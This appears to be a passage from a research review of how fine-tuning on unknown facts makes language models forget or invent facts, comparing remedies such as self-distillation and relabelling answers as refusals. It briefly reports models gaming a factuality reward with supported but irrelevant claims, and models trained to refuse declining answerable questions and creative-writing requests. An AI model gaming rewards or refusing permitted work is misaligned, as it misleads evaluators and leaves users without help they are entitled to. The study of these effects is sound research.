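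Finding out what the model knows takes the most work. At 170 attempts per question, sorting 10,000 examples takes 1.7 million answers, and the sorting would have to be repeated for another model because it knows different facts. Using fewer prompts would take less computation, but the developer would throw away more usable examples by mistake.

Longer answers are harder to sort into known and unknown. If a model knows 17 of the 20 facts in a biography, an exact match with a reference answer cannot detect this. Gekhman and colleagues say that applying their method to such data would require a new way to compare sampled text with the reference. Dang and colleagues add that facts and task instructions are often hard to separate, so discarding every example that might contain a new fact wastes much of the data.

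The facts that an imperfect filter misses can also do harm if they are all of one kind. Filtering too strictly is harmful too, since training only on HighlyKnown facts left both PaLM 2-S and the small Qwen model worse at recalling facts they knew less well.

### Relabelling unknown facts as "I don't know"

Filtering also removes examples that could teach a model to admit ignorance, so Gekhman and colleagues tried keeping the Unknown questions in their half-and-half set and replacing each answer with "I don't know". At its best epoch, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. At epoch 50, it answered 55.6% and again got 61.8% of those right.

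The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data attempted 58.7% and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all the test questions. Its accuracy is almost 19 points higher only when the questions it didn't attempt are left out. The table shows the results as shares of the whole test.

| Training answers for Unknown questions | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
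|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Best epoch | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best epoch | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers | Epoch 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Epoch 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best epoch, relabelling removed about 3,600 wrong answers and about 700 right ones. If answering "I don't know" does neither good nor harm, relabelling is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true of medical advice, but not of a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

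Relabelling reduced the loss from long training but did not remove it. Although the 61.8% figure stayed constant, the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 1.9 points between the best epoch and epoch 50, compared with 4.2 points without relabelling.

Some refusals were unnecessary. The base model could answer 67% of the test questions at least occasionally, but the relabelled model attempted only 58.7%. It must therefore have declined some questions it had a chance of getting right, amounting to at least 8% of the test. Many of these may have been WeaklyKnown questions, which it would usually have answered wrongly.

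Relabelling requires the same sorting as filtering, but mistakes do more harm. If the sorting marks a known fact as Unknown, filtering removes a useful example, while relabelling trains the model to deny knowing something it knows.

### Training only the attention layers

Updating only the attention layers prevents the model from learning most new facts, and the data doesn't need sorting. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the small Qwen model trained with this method correctly answered 93.1% of held-out questions whose answers it knew before fine-tuning, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

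The model learned the task slightly less well, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the Known training examples instead of 99.0%. Filtering out the Unknown examples worked better on both measures, giving 99.9% on the Known training examples and 95.8% on the held-out questions. Training only the attention layers is therefore mainly useful when a developer cannot easily tell which facts are new. It would be a poor choice if the model needs to learn some of those facts.

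The paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention layers to train. One appendix states that updating all four sets of attention weights does not prevent forgetting and that a developer has to update just one set. But the measurements it refers to support training all four, which gives 93.1% on held-out questions, slightly more than training any one set alone.

### Self-distillation

A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts needs a way to teach them without making it forget old ones. Dang and colleagues found similar damage when models learned the facts earlier, in a further round of pre-training on plain text. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to limit how far fine-tuning can change its answers.

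They first train the model for one epoch on Known examples only, which teaches it the answer format. They then save a copy, called the teacher, and never change it again. The model itself, now called the student, continues training on Known and Unknown examples together, with this loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The task loss is the usual one, which falls as the student gives more probability to the correct answer. The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same training example:

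distillation loss = τ² × average over the answer's tokens of Σ p ln(p / q)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree on every token. The weight λ sets how much the teacher matters. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and values below 1 increase the lead of the most probable tokens. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

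The student can still learn the answer to an Unknown example, even though part of the loss pulls it toward a teacher that does not know the answer. Suppose, as a made-up case, that the teacher is asked which country Bergadena is in and gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.2, while the training answer is Greece. With λ and τ both 1, and considering this example alone, the total loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and certainty about Greece. Greece then has a probability of 0.6 and is the student's most likely answer.

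| | Italy | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target of ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target with self-distillation | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Greece becomes the student's top answer, while Italy remains more likely than Spain by the same ratio as before. The exact numbers differ at the researchers' temperature of 0.5, but the student still minimizes its loss by giving the correct answer more than half of the probability.

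After 50 epochs of self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known questions was 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost 15 points. The self-distilled model learned 93.4% of the Unknown examples, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, at a similar pace. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, self-distillation gave a held-out accuracy of about 95%, roughly 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

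Self-distillation helped even more with MaybeKnown facts, which the model knew less securely. The small Qwen model ended at about 58% on these questions, instead of 43%. On WeaklyKnown questions, self-distillation made almost no difference (about 13% versus 14%), but the model could rarely answer those to begin with.

The timing of the teacher copy matters. When the researchers copied the model before any fine-tuning, the student learned the new facts much more slowly and ended with the lowest held-out accuracy of any timing tested, perhaps because the teacher had not yet learned the answer format. Copies made after the first epoch also worked less well, and later copies did worse.

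With the weight λ at 0.1 or 0.5, the student learned the new facts quickly but forgot more than at 1.5, where it needed many more epochs to learn them. Higher temperatures made learning steadier but also increased forgetting.

Self-distillation also takes extra computation, because both the teacher and the student have to process each training example. A developer could in principle reduce this by storing the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens once and then training without the teacher. In the experiment with 10,000 invented city-like places, comparing only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points instead of 10. Comparing 76 random tokens gave no protection.

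### Penalties on changes to the weights

Unlike self-distillation, which restricts the model's outputs, older methods restrict its weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested several of these methods, along with LoRA, on the same examples. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. A snapshot penalty pulls each weight back towards its value in a saved copy of the model by adding a loss term proportional to the square of the distance.

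Elastic weight consolidation is a more selective snapshot penalty. It estimates how much the model's predictions depend on each weight, then penalises changes to the important weights more heavily:

penalty = λ × Σ importance of weight × (new value − old value)²

The table shows each method at its best setting.

| Method | Held-out known questions | Unknown training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
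| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Snapshot penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

When the researchers strengthened the elastic weight consolidation penalty, held-out accuracy rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. It still retained fewer of the old facts than the model trained with self-distillation.

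The comparison may be a little unfair to elastic weight consolidation, which normally estimates how important each weight is from the data behind the old knowledge. The pre-training text was unavailable, so the researchers used a sample of the Known examples instead. These examples cover only a handful of relations and probably give a poor estimate of which weights matter for everything else the model knows. But the held-out questions came from the same relations, so the sample should have been a fairly good substitute for this test.

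The snapshot penalty helps rule out the explanation that self-distillation works simply because it ties the model to an earlier copy of itself, since the penalty does that too. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the benefit to controlling the model's output probabilities. In their account of interference, new facts disturb old answers through these probabilities.

### Known facts at the end of training

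Dang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy called KnownPatch. The developer sets aside a small number of examples that the model clearly knows and trains the model on them last. Finding a few hundred such examples is much easier than finding every unknown fact in a large dataset.

They tested this in a severe case, where all the training examples before the final batch were unknown. Known examples made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained one model on randomly shuffled data and another on the same number of examples, all known. The shuffled comparison tests whether the order of the examples matters or only the presence of known facts.

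At every ratio, the model did better when it was trained on the known facts last than when they were shuffled in with the unknown ones. A final batch of 5% recovered much of the accuracy lost on questions about invented people, and 20% brought the model close to the one trained only on known facts. On real questions from EntityQuestions, the model nearly matched the one trained only on known facts with 5%, and did slightly better than it with 20%.

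Even when the final batch left out one of the four attributes, such as birth years, accuracy on that attribute improved substantially. KnownPatch also improved accuracy on the reasoning tasks, and it improved accuracy on direct questions when the final batch contained only reasoning examples. These results would be hard to explain if training on unknown facts had erased the old ones. They fit better with the recovery that Zheng and colleagues saw after brief retraining.

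These results measure recall of known facts, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model can still recall after the final batch. Training on that batch could make it forget some of them, just as learning the new facts interfered with its recall of old ones. A developer who wants the model to retain the new facts would have to test for this before relying on the method.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite order, with popular facts before obscure ones, so that the model first learns from the popular facts to attend to the subject. They leave testing this to future work. Judging by the KnownPatch results, a developer who does train on obscure facts late should still follow them with a few well-known ones.

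### Gradual learning and replay

Replay, which means mixing old material into the new training data, only partly prevented the collapse in the small models trained on biographies. With large models, developers often can't access the original pre-training text, so they have to replay questions the model can already answer.

Li and colleagues combined replay with a method they call gradual learning. They first fine-tuned a model on MaybeKnown questions and sorted the collection again. In a second stage, they trained the model on every question that was now MaybeKnown, whatever its original grade. At the start of each epoch, they added a fresh sample of the questions that were now HighlyKnown, with a replay ratio of 0.2. They also halved the initial learning rate.

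| Model | Before fine-tuning | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.93% | 32.98% | 33.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.55% | 39.16% | 39.59% |

The second stage added less than one point in both cases. A further round with Qwen2-7B gave 33.79%, which was no improvement. The researchers report the highest test accuracy from any epoch, which somewhat inflates every version's score and makes differences this small less certain.

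Replay contributed only 0.18 points of the gain, as the second stage reached 33.62% without it. On test questions that were originally HighlyKnown, accuracy was 85.0% after the first stage, 86.6% after a second stage without replay and 86.9% with it. Most of the recovery therefore came from the other questions in the second stage, including some that the model had known well until the first stage weakened that knowledge.

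According to the paper's abstract, the method increases the knowledge acquired in fine-tuning by 24%. This figure compares the gains from the two stages on the training questions. With Qwen2-7B, the first stage raised the number of HighlyKnown questions by 15,533, and the second raised it by another 3,732, which is 24% of the first increase. The second stage therefore raised the total number of HighlyKnown questions by 7.5%.

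Gradual learning adds few new facts. Only 1,932 of the questions originally Unknown to Qwen2-7B, less than 3%, had become MaybeKnown and could enter the second stage. Leaving them out did not change test accuracy, which was 33.62% without replay. The method is better at strengthening partial knowledge than at teaching a model something new.

### Choosing a remedy

The studies used different models, training sets and tests, so the figures below do not show which remedy works best. "Known answers" means accuracy on held-out questions that the model reliably answered before fine-tuning.

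| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 43.0% of test answers right, instead of 38.8% | Most new facts; needs a suitable development set | PaLM 2-S, half Unknown examples |
| Filtering out Unknown examples | 95.8% of known answers, instead of 78.0% | All the filtered facts; repeated questioning of the model | Qwen 2.5 1.5B; similar tests on PaLM 2-S and two larger models |
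| Relabelling as "I don't know" | Wrong answers fall from 57.0% to 22.4% of the test | Right answers fall from 43.0% to 36.3%; same sorting as filtering | PaLM 2-S, half Unknown examples |
| Training only attention layers | 93.1% of known answers, instead of 78.0% | Nearly all new facts; slightly weaker task learning | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% of known answers, instead of 78.0% | About 1 point of new facts; computing for a second model | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
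| Weight penalties and LoRA | 80–83% of known answers, instead of 78.0% | Up to 4 points of new facts, and far more with strong penalties | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
| Known facts last | Much of the accuracy lost to unknown facts | A supply of known examples; possibly some new facts | Mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, with repeats on models up to 32 billion parameters |
| Gradual learning with replay | 86.9% of HighlyKnown test answers, instead of 85.0% after one stage | Sorting all the questions twice; most new facts | Qwen2-7B; overall accuracy also on Llama 3 8B |

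## Other models, sizes, training methods and tasks

Researchers tried most of the remedies on one small model but have found the damage in models of many sizes. The table lists the main tests. For Dang and colleagues, it gives the average relative loss on a type of fact when all the training examples of that type were unknown to the model.

| Model | Parameters | Study | Facts tested | Effect of training on unknown facts |
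|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 44 million | Zucchet and colleagues | Invented people | Recall collapsed within a few hundred steps |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Dang and colleagues | Invented people | Relative loss of 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | Dang and colleagues | Invented people | Relative loss of 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | Kaplan and colleagues | Real facts | 17.8 points below training on known facts only |
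| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 7 and 8 billion | Kaplan and colleagues | Real facts | 11–12 points below training on known facts only |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | Dang and colleagues | Invented people | Relative loss of 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Dang and colleagues | Invented people | Relative loss of 74.0% |
| PaLM 2 | Undisclosed | Gekhman and colleagues | Real facts | Up to 14 points, depending on the mixture and length of training |

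### Does the effect shrink in larger models?

The two teams that tested several sizes got different results. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the larger models lost somewhat less. The difference between sizes was smaller on MaybeKnown facts, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 21 points and the two larger models lost 18 to 19.

Dang and colleagues found the largest relative losses in their two largest models. They trained these for one epoch instead of three and at half the learning rate, so longer training cannot explain this. But they report only relative losses for these models, and a larger model may have memorised more of the invented biographies and so had more to lose. On real questions from across EntityQuestions, the average relative losses were 10.7%, 17.7%, 13.3% and 9.7%, in order of model size, which shows no trend. The individual results varied widely.

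All these experiments fixed the share of unknown facts in advance. In practice, a larger model knows more, so fewer of the facts in a given dataset will be new to it. Fine-tuning on the same dataset could therefore harm a larger model less, even if each unknown fact does as much harm as it would in a smaller one.

Ye and colleagues also saw losses in a LLaMA 3 model with 70 billion parameters, a size that Dang and colleagues leave to future work. None of the tests in the table let a model reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts that a model cannot recall directly, so it might also recover some of the answers lost through fine-tuning.

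These teams also trained the models themselves instead of using a commercial fine-tuning service. Customers of such services often start from a model that already follows instructions, but most of the models in the table were base models.

### How many facts fit in a low-rank adapter?

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* comes closer to that situation. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. They froze it and trained only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix W that it modifies:

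new W = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, so adapting a matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs adds only r × (d₁ + d₂) trainable parameters. The researchers used a rank of 1, the lowest possible, and adapted only the feed-forward layers. This gave about 1.8 million trainable parameters, or 0.02% of the model's total.

Even this adapter had plenty of capacity. Versions trained on between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts each learned at least 98% of them within ten epochs. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random tokens, which a model can only memorise. On two Qwen2.5 models, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the Llama adapter could hold about 3.5 million bits, or more than 1,000 bits for each of 3,000 facts, while spelling out a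 five-token answer takes about 85 bits.

The model nevertheless got worse at other things. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that Ghosal and colleagues also used, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The fourth column shows how many of 2,732 facts went from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and the last shows how many of 21,036 questions the model declined to answer.

| Unknown facts in training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HighlyKnown facts lost | Refusals |
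|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 38.2% | – | 3,189 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% | 5 | 758 |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% | 409 | 0 |
| 50 | 66.0% | 30.6% | 392 | 0 |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% | 314 | 1 |
| 500 | 64.9% | 29.0% | – | – |
| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% | – | – |

The damage did not grow steadily with the number of facts. Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on 500 did. The model trained on ten facts kept giving the same few answers to unrelated questions. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 attempts. These repeated answers accounted for 29% of the lost HighlyKnown facts after training on ten facts, but only 5% after training on 100. A tiny training set with few different answers may push a model towards those answers, much as new facts with a narrow range of answers did in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

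The refusals disappeared almost at once. Every training example had an answer, so the model may have learned always to give one, whether or not the facts were new. The researchers did not train an adapter on known facts alone, so they cannot tell how much of the damage came from new facts rather than from this kind of training in general.

They tried adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each Unknown one. With 3,000 Unknown facts, this cut the share of facts that moved down a grade from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the adapter learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten epochs. When they instead added ten paraphrases of each new question, the adapter still learned 99% of the new facts, but the MMLU score fell to 44.1%. In a brief check on Mistral 7B, quality also fell as the model learned more facts.

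Using a low-rank adapter does little by itself to keep a model from losing answers it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues' larger adapters preserved only slightly more of those answers than training the whole model, 3.4 points more at rank 16 and 5.4 at rank 64.

The adapter's placement seems to matter more. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter in the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of nearly the same size in the attention layers stored 0.53. This fits the finding that a model learns almost no new facts when training changes only its attention layers.

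### Continued pre-training

Developers can also add knowledge by continuing to pre-train the model on new text. Becker and colleagues consider this better suited to the purpose than supervised fine-tuning, but it can do the same kind of damage.

Dang and colleagues joined questions and answers about their invented people into running text and continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on it. As in their fine-tuning experiment, they replaced the known people with unknown ones for one attribute at a time. They repeated the test in three ways that increased the number of updates. The table gives accuracy on known people, first after training on known facts only, then after training with unknown people for that attribute.

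| Version | Birth years | Majors |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 65.5% → 56.0% | 42.9% → 36.8% |
| Batches of 1 instead of 16 | 41.9% → 1.9% | 35.6% → 1.8% |
| Pieces of 32 tokens instead of 512 | 47.7% → 8.1% | 52.0% → 2.7% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% → 13.0% | 54.5% → 1.3% |

The original run did modest damage. In the longer runs, the models were about as accurate on majors as random guessing (2%). Dang and colleagues conclude that the number of updates alone may determine how severe the damage is.

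Smaller batches and shorter pieces did some harm on their own, lowering accuracy on birth years even when all the training facts were known. The run with ten times as much data avoids this problem, since more training on known facts raised accuracy on birth years to 81.7%, while training on unknown facts cut it to 13.0%. This is a severe test, however, because the text was much narrower than ordinary pre-training text and contained no known examples of the affected attribute.

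### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning sets contain requests to explain, write or summarise something, with facts scattered through the replies, rather than short factual questions. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned those facts into short questions. The researchers held back 1,000 of these questions and measured accuracy on the 229 whose answers Qwen knew well.

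With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the end. At that point, the model answered 17 fewer questions correctly than at its peak and six fewer than at the start.

The comparison with the peak shows how much recall fell in the last two epochs, which helps a developer decide when to stop training. The comparison with the start shows whether the finished model recalls less than the original. The early rise probably came from the model learning how to reply, and it may have hidden the loss of some facts, so the comparison with the start could understate the damage. The peak is the highest of 18 measurements across three runs, so it is probably a little too high by chance, which would exaggerate the later drop. With only 229 questions, a net change of six could also easily be due to chance.

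The researchers also tested two of their remedies on the same data. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the model's reply to a reference reply on 200 instructions, counting each tie as half a win.

| Training | Final factual accuracy | Change from start | Change from peak | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | −2.6 | −7.4 | 50.5% |
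| Self-distillation | 85.2% | +3.1 | −1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | +4.3 | −0.9 | 47.2% |

With both remedies, the model kept most of its early gain. Self-distillation did not visibly lower the quality of replies. Training only the attention layers may have lowered it slightly, but the 3.3-point difference from ordinary fine-tuning amounts to about seven instructions, and the untrained model's score varied by two points between evaluations.

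These results suggest that training on ordinary instruction data can make a model forget facts it already knew. The researchers did not repeat the training with the unknown facts removed, so the results do not show that those facts caused the forgetting. Both remedies restrict how the model can change, so they might also reduce forgetting with other causes.

### Biographies written with outside help

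In a long answer, the model must choose which facts to include as well as get them right. Studies of long answers usually count every false claim, including claims about things the model never knew, so they come closer than the question-answering experiments to testing Goldberg's worry about made-up answers.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this with biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents to consult. They then trained separate copies of the model on each set and asked them for biographies of 183 other people, without documents. They scored the new biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

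They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In one version, both answers came from the model's memory and the more accurate one was preferred. In the other, the preferred answer was the one written using documents.

| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
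|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original model, consulting documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate over less accurate | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, written with documents over written from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

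Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. With supervised fine-tuning, it made only about two more errors per biography. With DPO, the model trained to prefer biographies written with documents made 14 more errors per biography than the other DPO model.

It also made more claims, about 48 per biography instead of 36. The training biographies written with documents contained slightly fewer facts than those written from memory, so the model was not just copying longer texts. Lin and colleagues think the documents supplied facts that the model did not know, and that training on those facts encouraged it to state unfamiliar things. They did not check which facts the model knew, so other differences between the two sets of biographies may have contributed.

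### Matching long answers to what the model knows

Lin and colleagues concluded that a model should learn from its own answers when a request calls for facts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 70B on its own answers to factual requests and human-written replies to the rest. Its biography score was 49.5%, compared with 44.7% when all the replies were human-written.

Later tests found little or no benefit. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the 70-billion-parameter models and got scores of 54.6% and 53.9%, a difference of 0.7 points. They count the method's factual gain as reproduced because the final score, after DPO, was higher than the published one. But all their scores were higher than the published ones, including the score for ordinary fine-tuning, so the higher final score does not show that the method helped.

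Becker and colleagues tried the supervised part of the method on Qwen 3 4B and also found no improvement. They point out that a model's own answers can be wrong and training on those errors may reinforce them.

The alternative, Recall Rewrite, keeps the human-written reply but removes what the model does not know. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the reply into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

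The researchers compared this with UNIT-cut, an existing method that removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. They trained on 3,468 prompts, then asked each model about 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu test. The counts of unsupported claims below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
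|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| Model's own | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore on biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%, but this version of the score counts a refusal as perfectly accurate, and the model refused to write biographies for half of the people. The biographies it did write averaged about 52%. Even that figure overstates the improvement, because the model mostly refused to write about people for whom ordinary fine-tuning had led to false claims, so the remaining people were easier to write about accurately.

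Whether the method is worth using depends on the subject. On biographies, it removed about 7,000 false claims but also 2,500 true ones. On WildHalu, where the ordinary model was already more accurate, it removed more true claims than false ones.

UNIT-cut had a smaller effect, but the result is easier to interpret. It reduced false claims in biographies by about a third with almost no change in the number of true claims or refusals, so the gain did not come from refusing to answer or leaving out true details.

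Rewriting also changes the length and style of the training answers and adds refusals. To separate these changes from the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which factual claims were kept. The results are for biographies.

| Known share of factual claims | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
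|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The training answers with only known claims were the longest, so imitating shorter answers does not explain why the model trained on them was more accurate. Making half of the claims unknown lowered accuracy by 12 points, but making the rest unknown had almost no further effect. Gekhman and colleagues instead found a roughly steady decline on closed-book questions, although the two studies used different measures.

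All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but only the first taught the model to refuse often. This may be because a model can learn to answer when it knows something and refuse when it does not, as long as its training answers stay within what it knows. Answers full of unknown claims contradict that rule. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. Because it refused more often, the first model also wrote about fewer, probably easier, people, which accounts for some of its higher accuracy. On WildHalu, where it refused less often, the accuracy gap was about 6 points.

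Recall Rewrite gave similar results with OLMo 3 7B. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and the number of refusals rose from 3 to 120. The method's main side effect was excessive caution. The Qwen model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on four general tests, including coding and mathematics, fell by only 0.9 points.

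Meta used a related procedure for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the principle that post-training, the stage after pre-training, should help a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a question about each, and sampled its answers without the passage. Llama 3 then judged the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers had Llama 3 write a refusal to use as training data. Unlike removing unknown claims, this procedure keeps the unknown questions in the data to teach the model when to decline.

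### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, such as DPO, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself. Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B after each stage. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning.

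Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229, so the improvement probably came largely from declining to answer about obscure people. On WildHalu, where refusals stayed rare, the share of supported claims hardly changed. These later stages can offset some of the harm from fine-tuning, at least by making a model more cautious, but the comparison does not show how they would interact with training on unknown facts.

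Training aimed at factual accuracy does not reliably improve it. Amatya and colleagues applied five such methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using preference training or reinforcement learning. With two exceptions on long answers, none significantly improved on the original model in any of four tests. Two of the methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points.

The models often earned the reward without becoming more useful. One reward counted any supported claim, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Common scoring tools also credit supported but irrelevant claims, so scores for biographies can rise without the biographies getting better. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of long answers by 4 to 15 points.

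Reinforcement learning may cause less of the damage that comes from storing new facts, because it teaches fewer of them. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, the supervised adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO adapter. The researchers also planted secret two-digit numbers in some training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in these numbers and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed them, which left GRPO little or nothing to reinforce.

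An Unknown fact is in much the same position. The model does not produce the answer in 170 attempts, so reinforcement learning would rarely teach it. Reinforcement learning could still encourage guessing if it penalized wrong answers no more than refusals, but Tan and colleagues did not measure hallucination. DPO can train a model on Unknown facts when the preferred answers come from a source other than the model, as they did in the version of the biography experiment that did the most harm.
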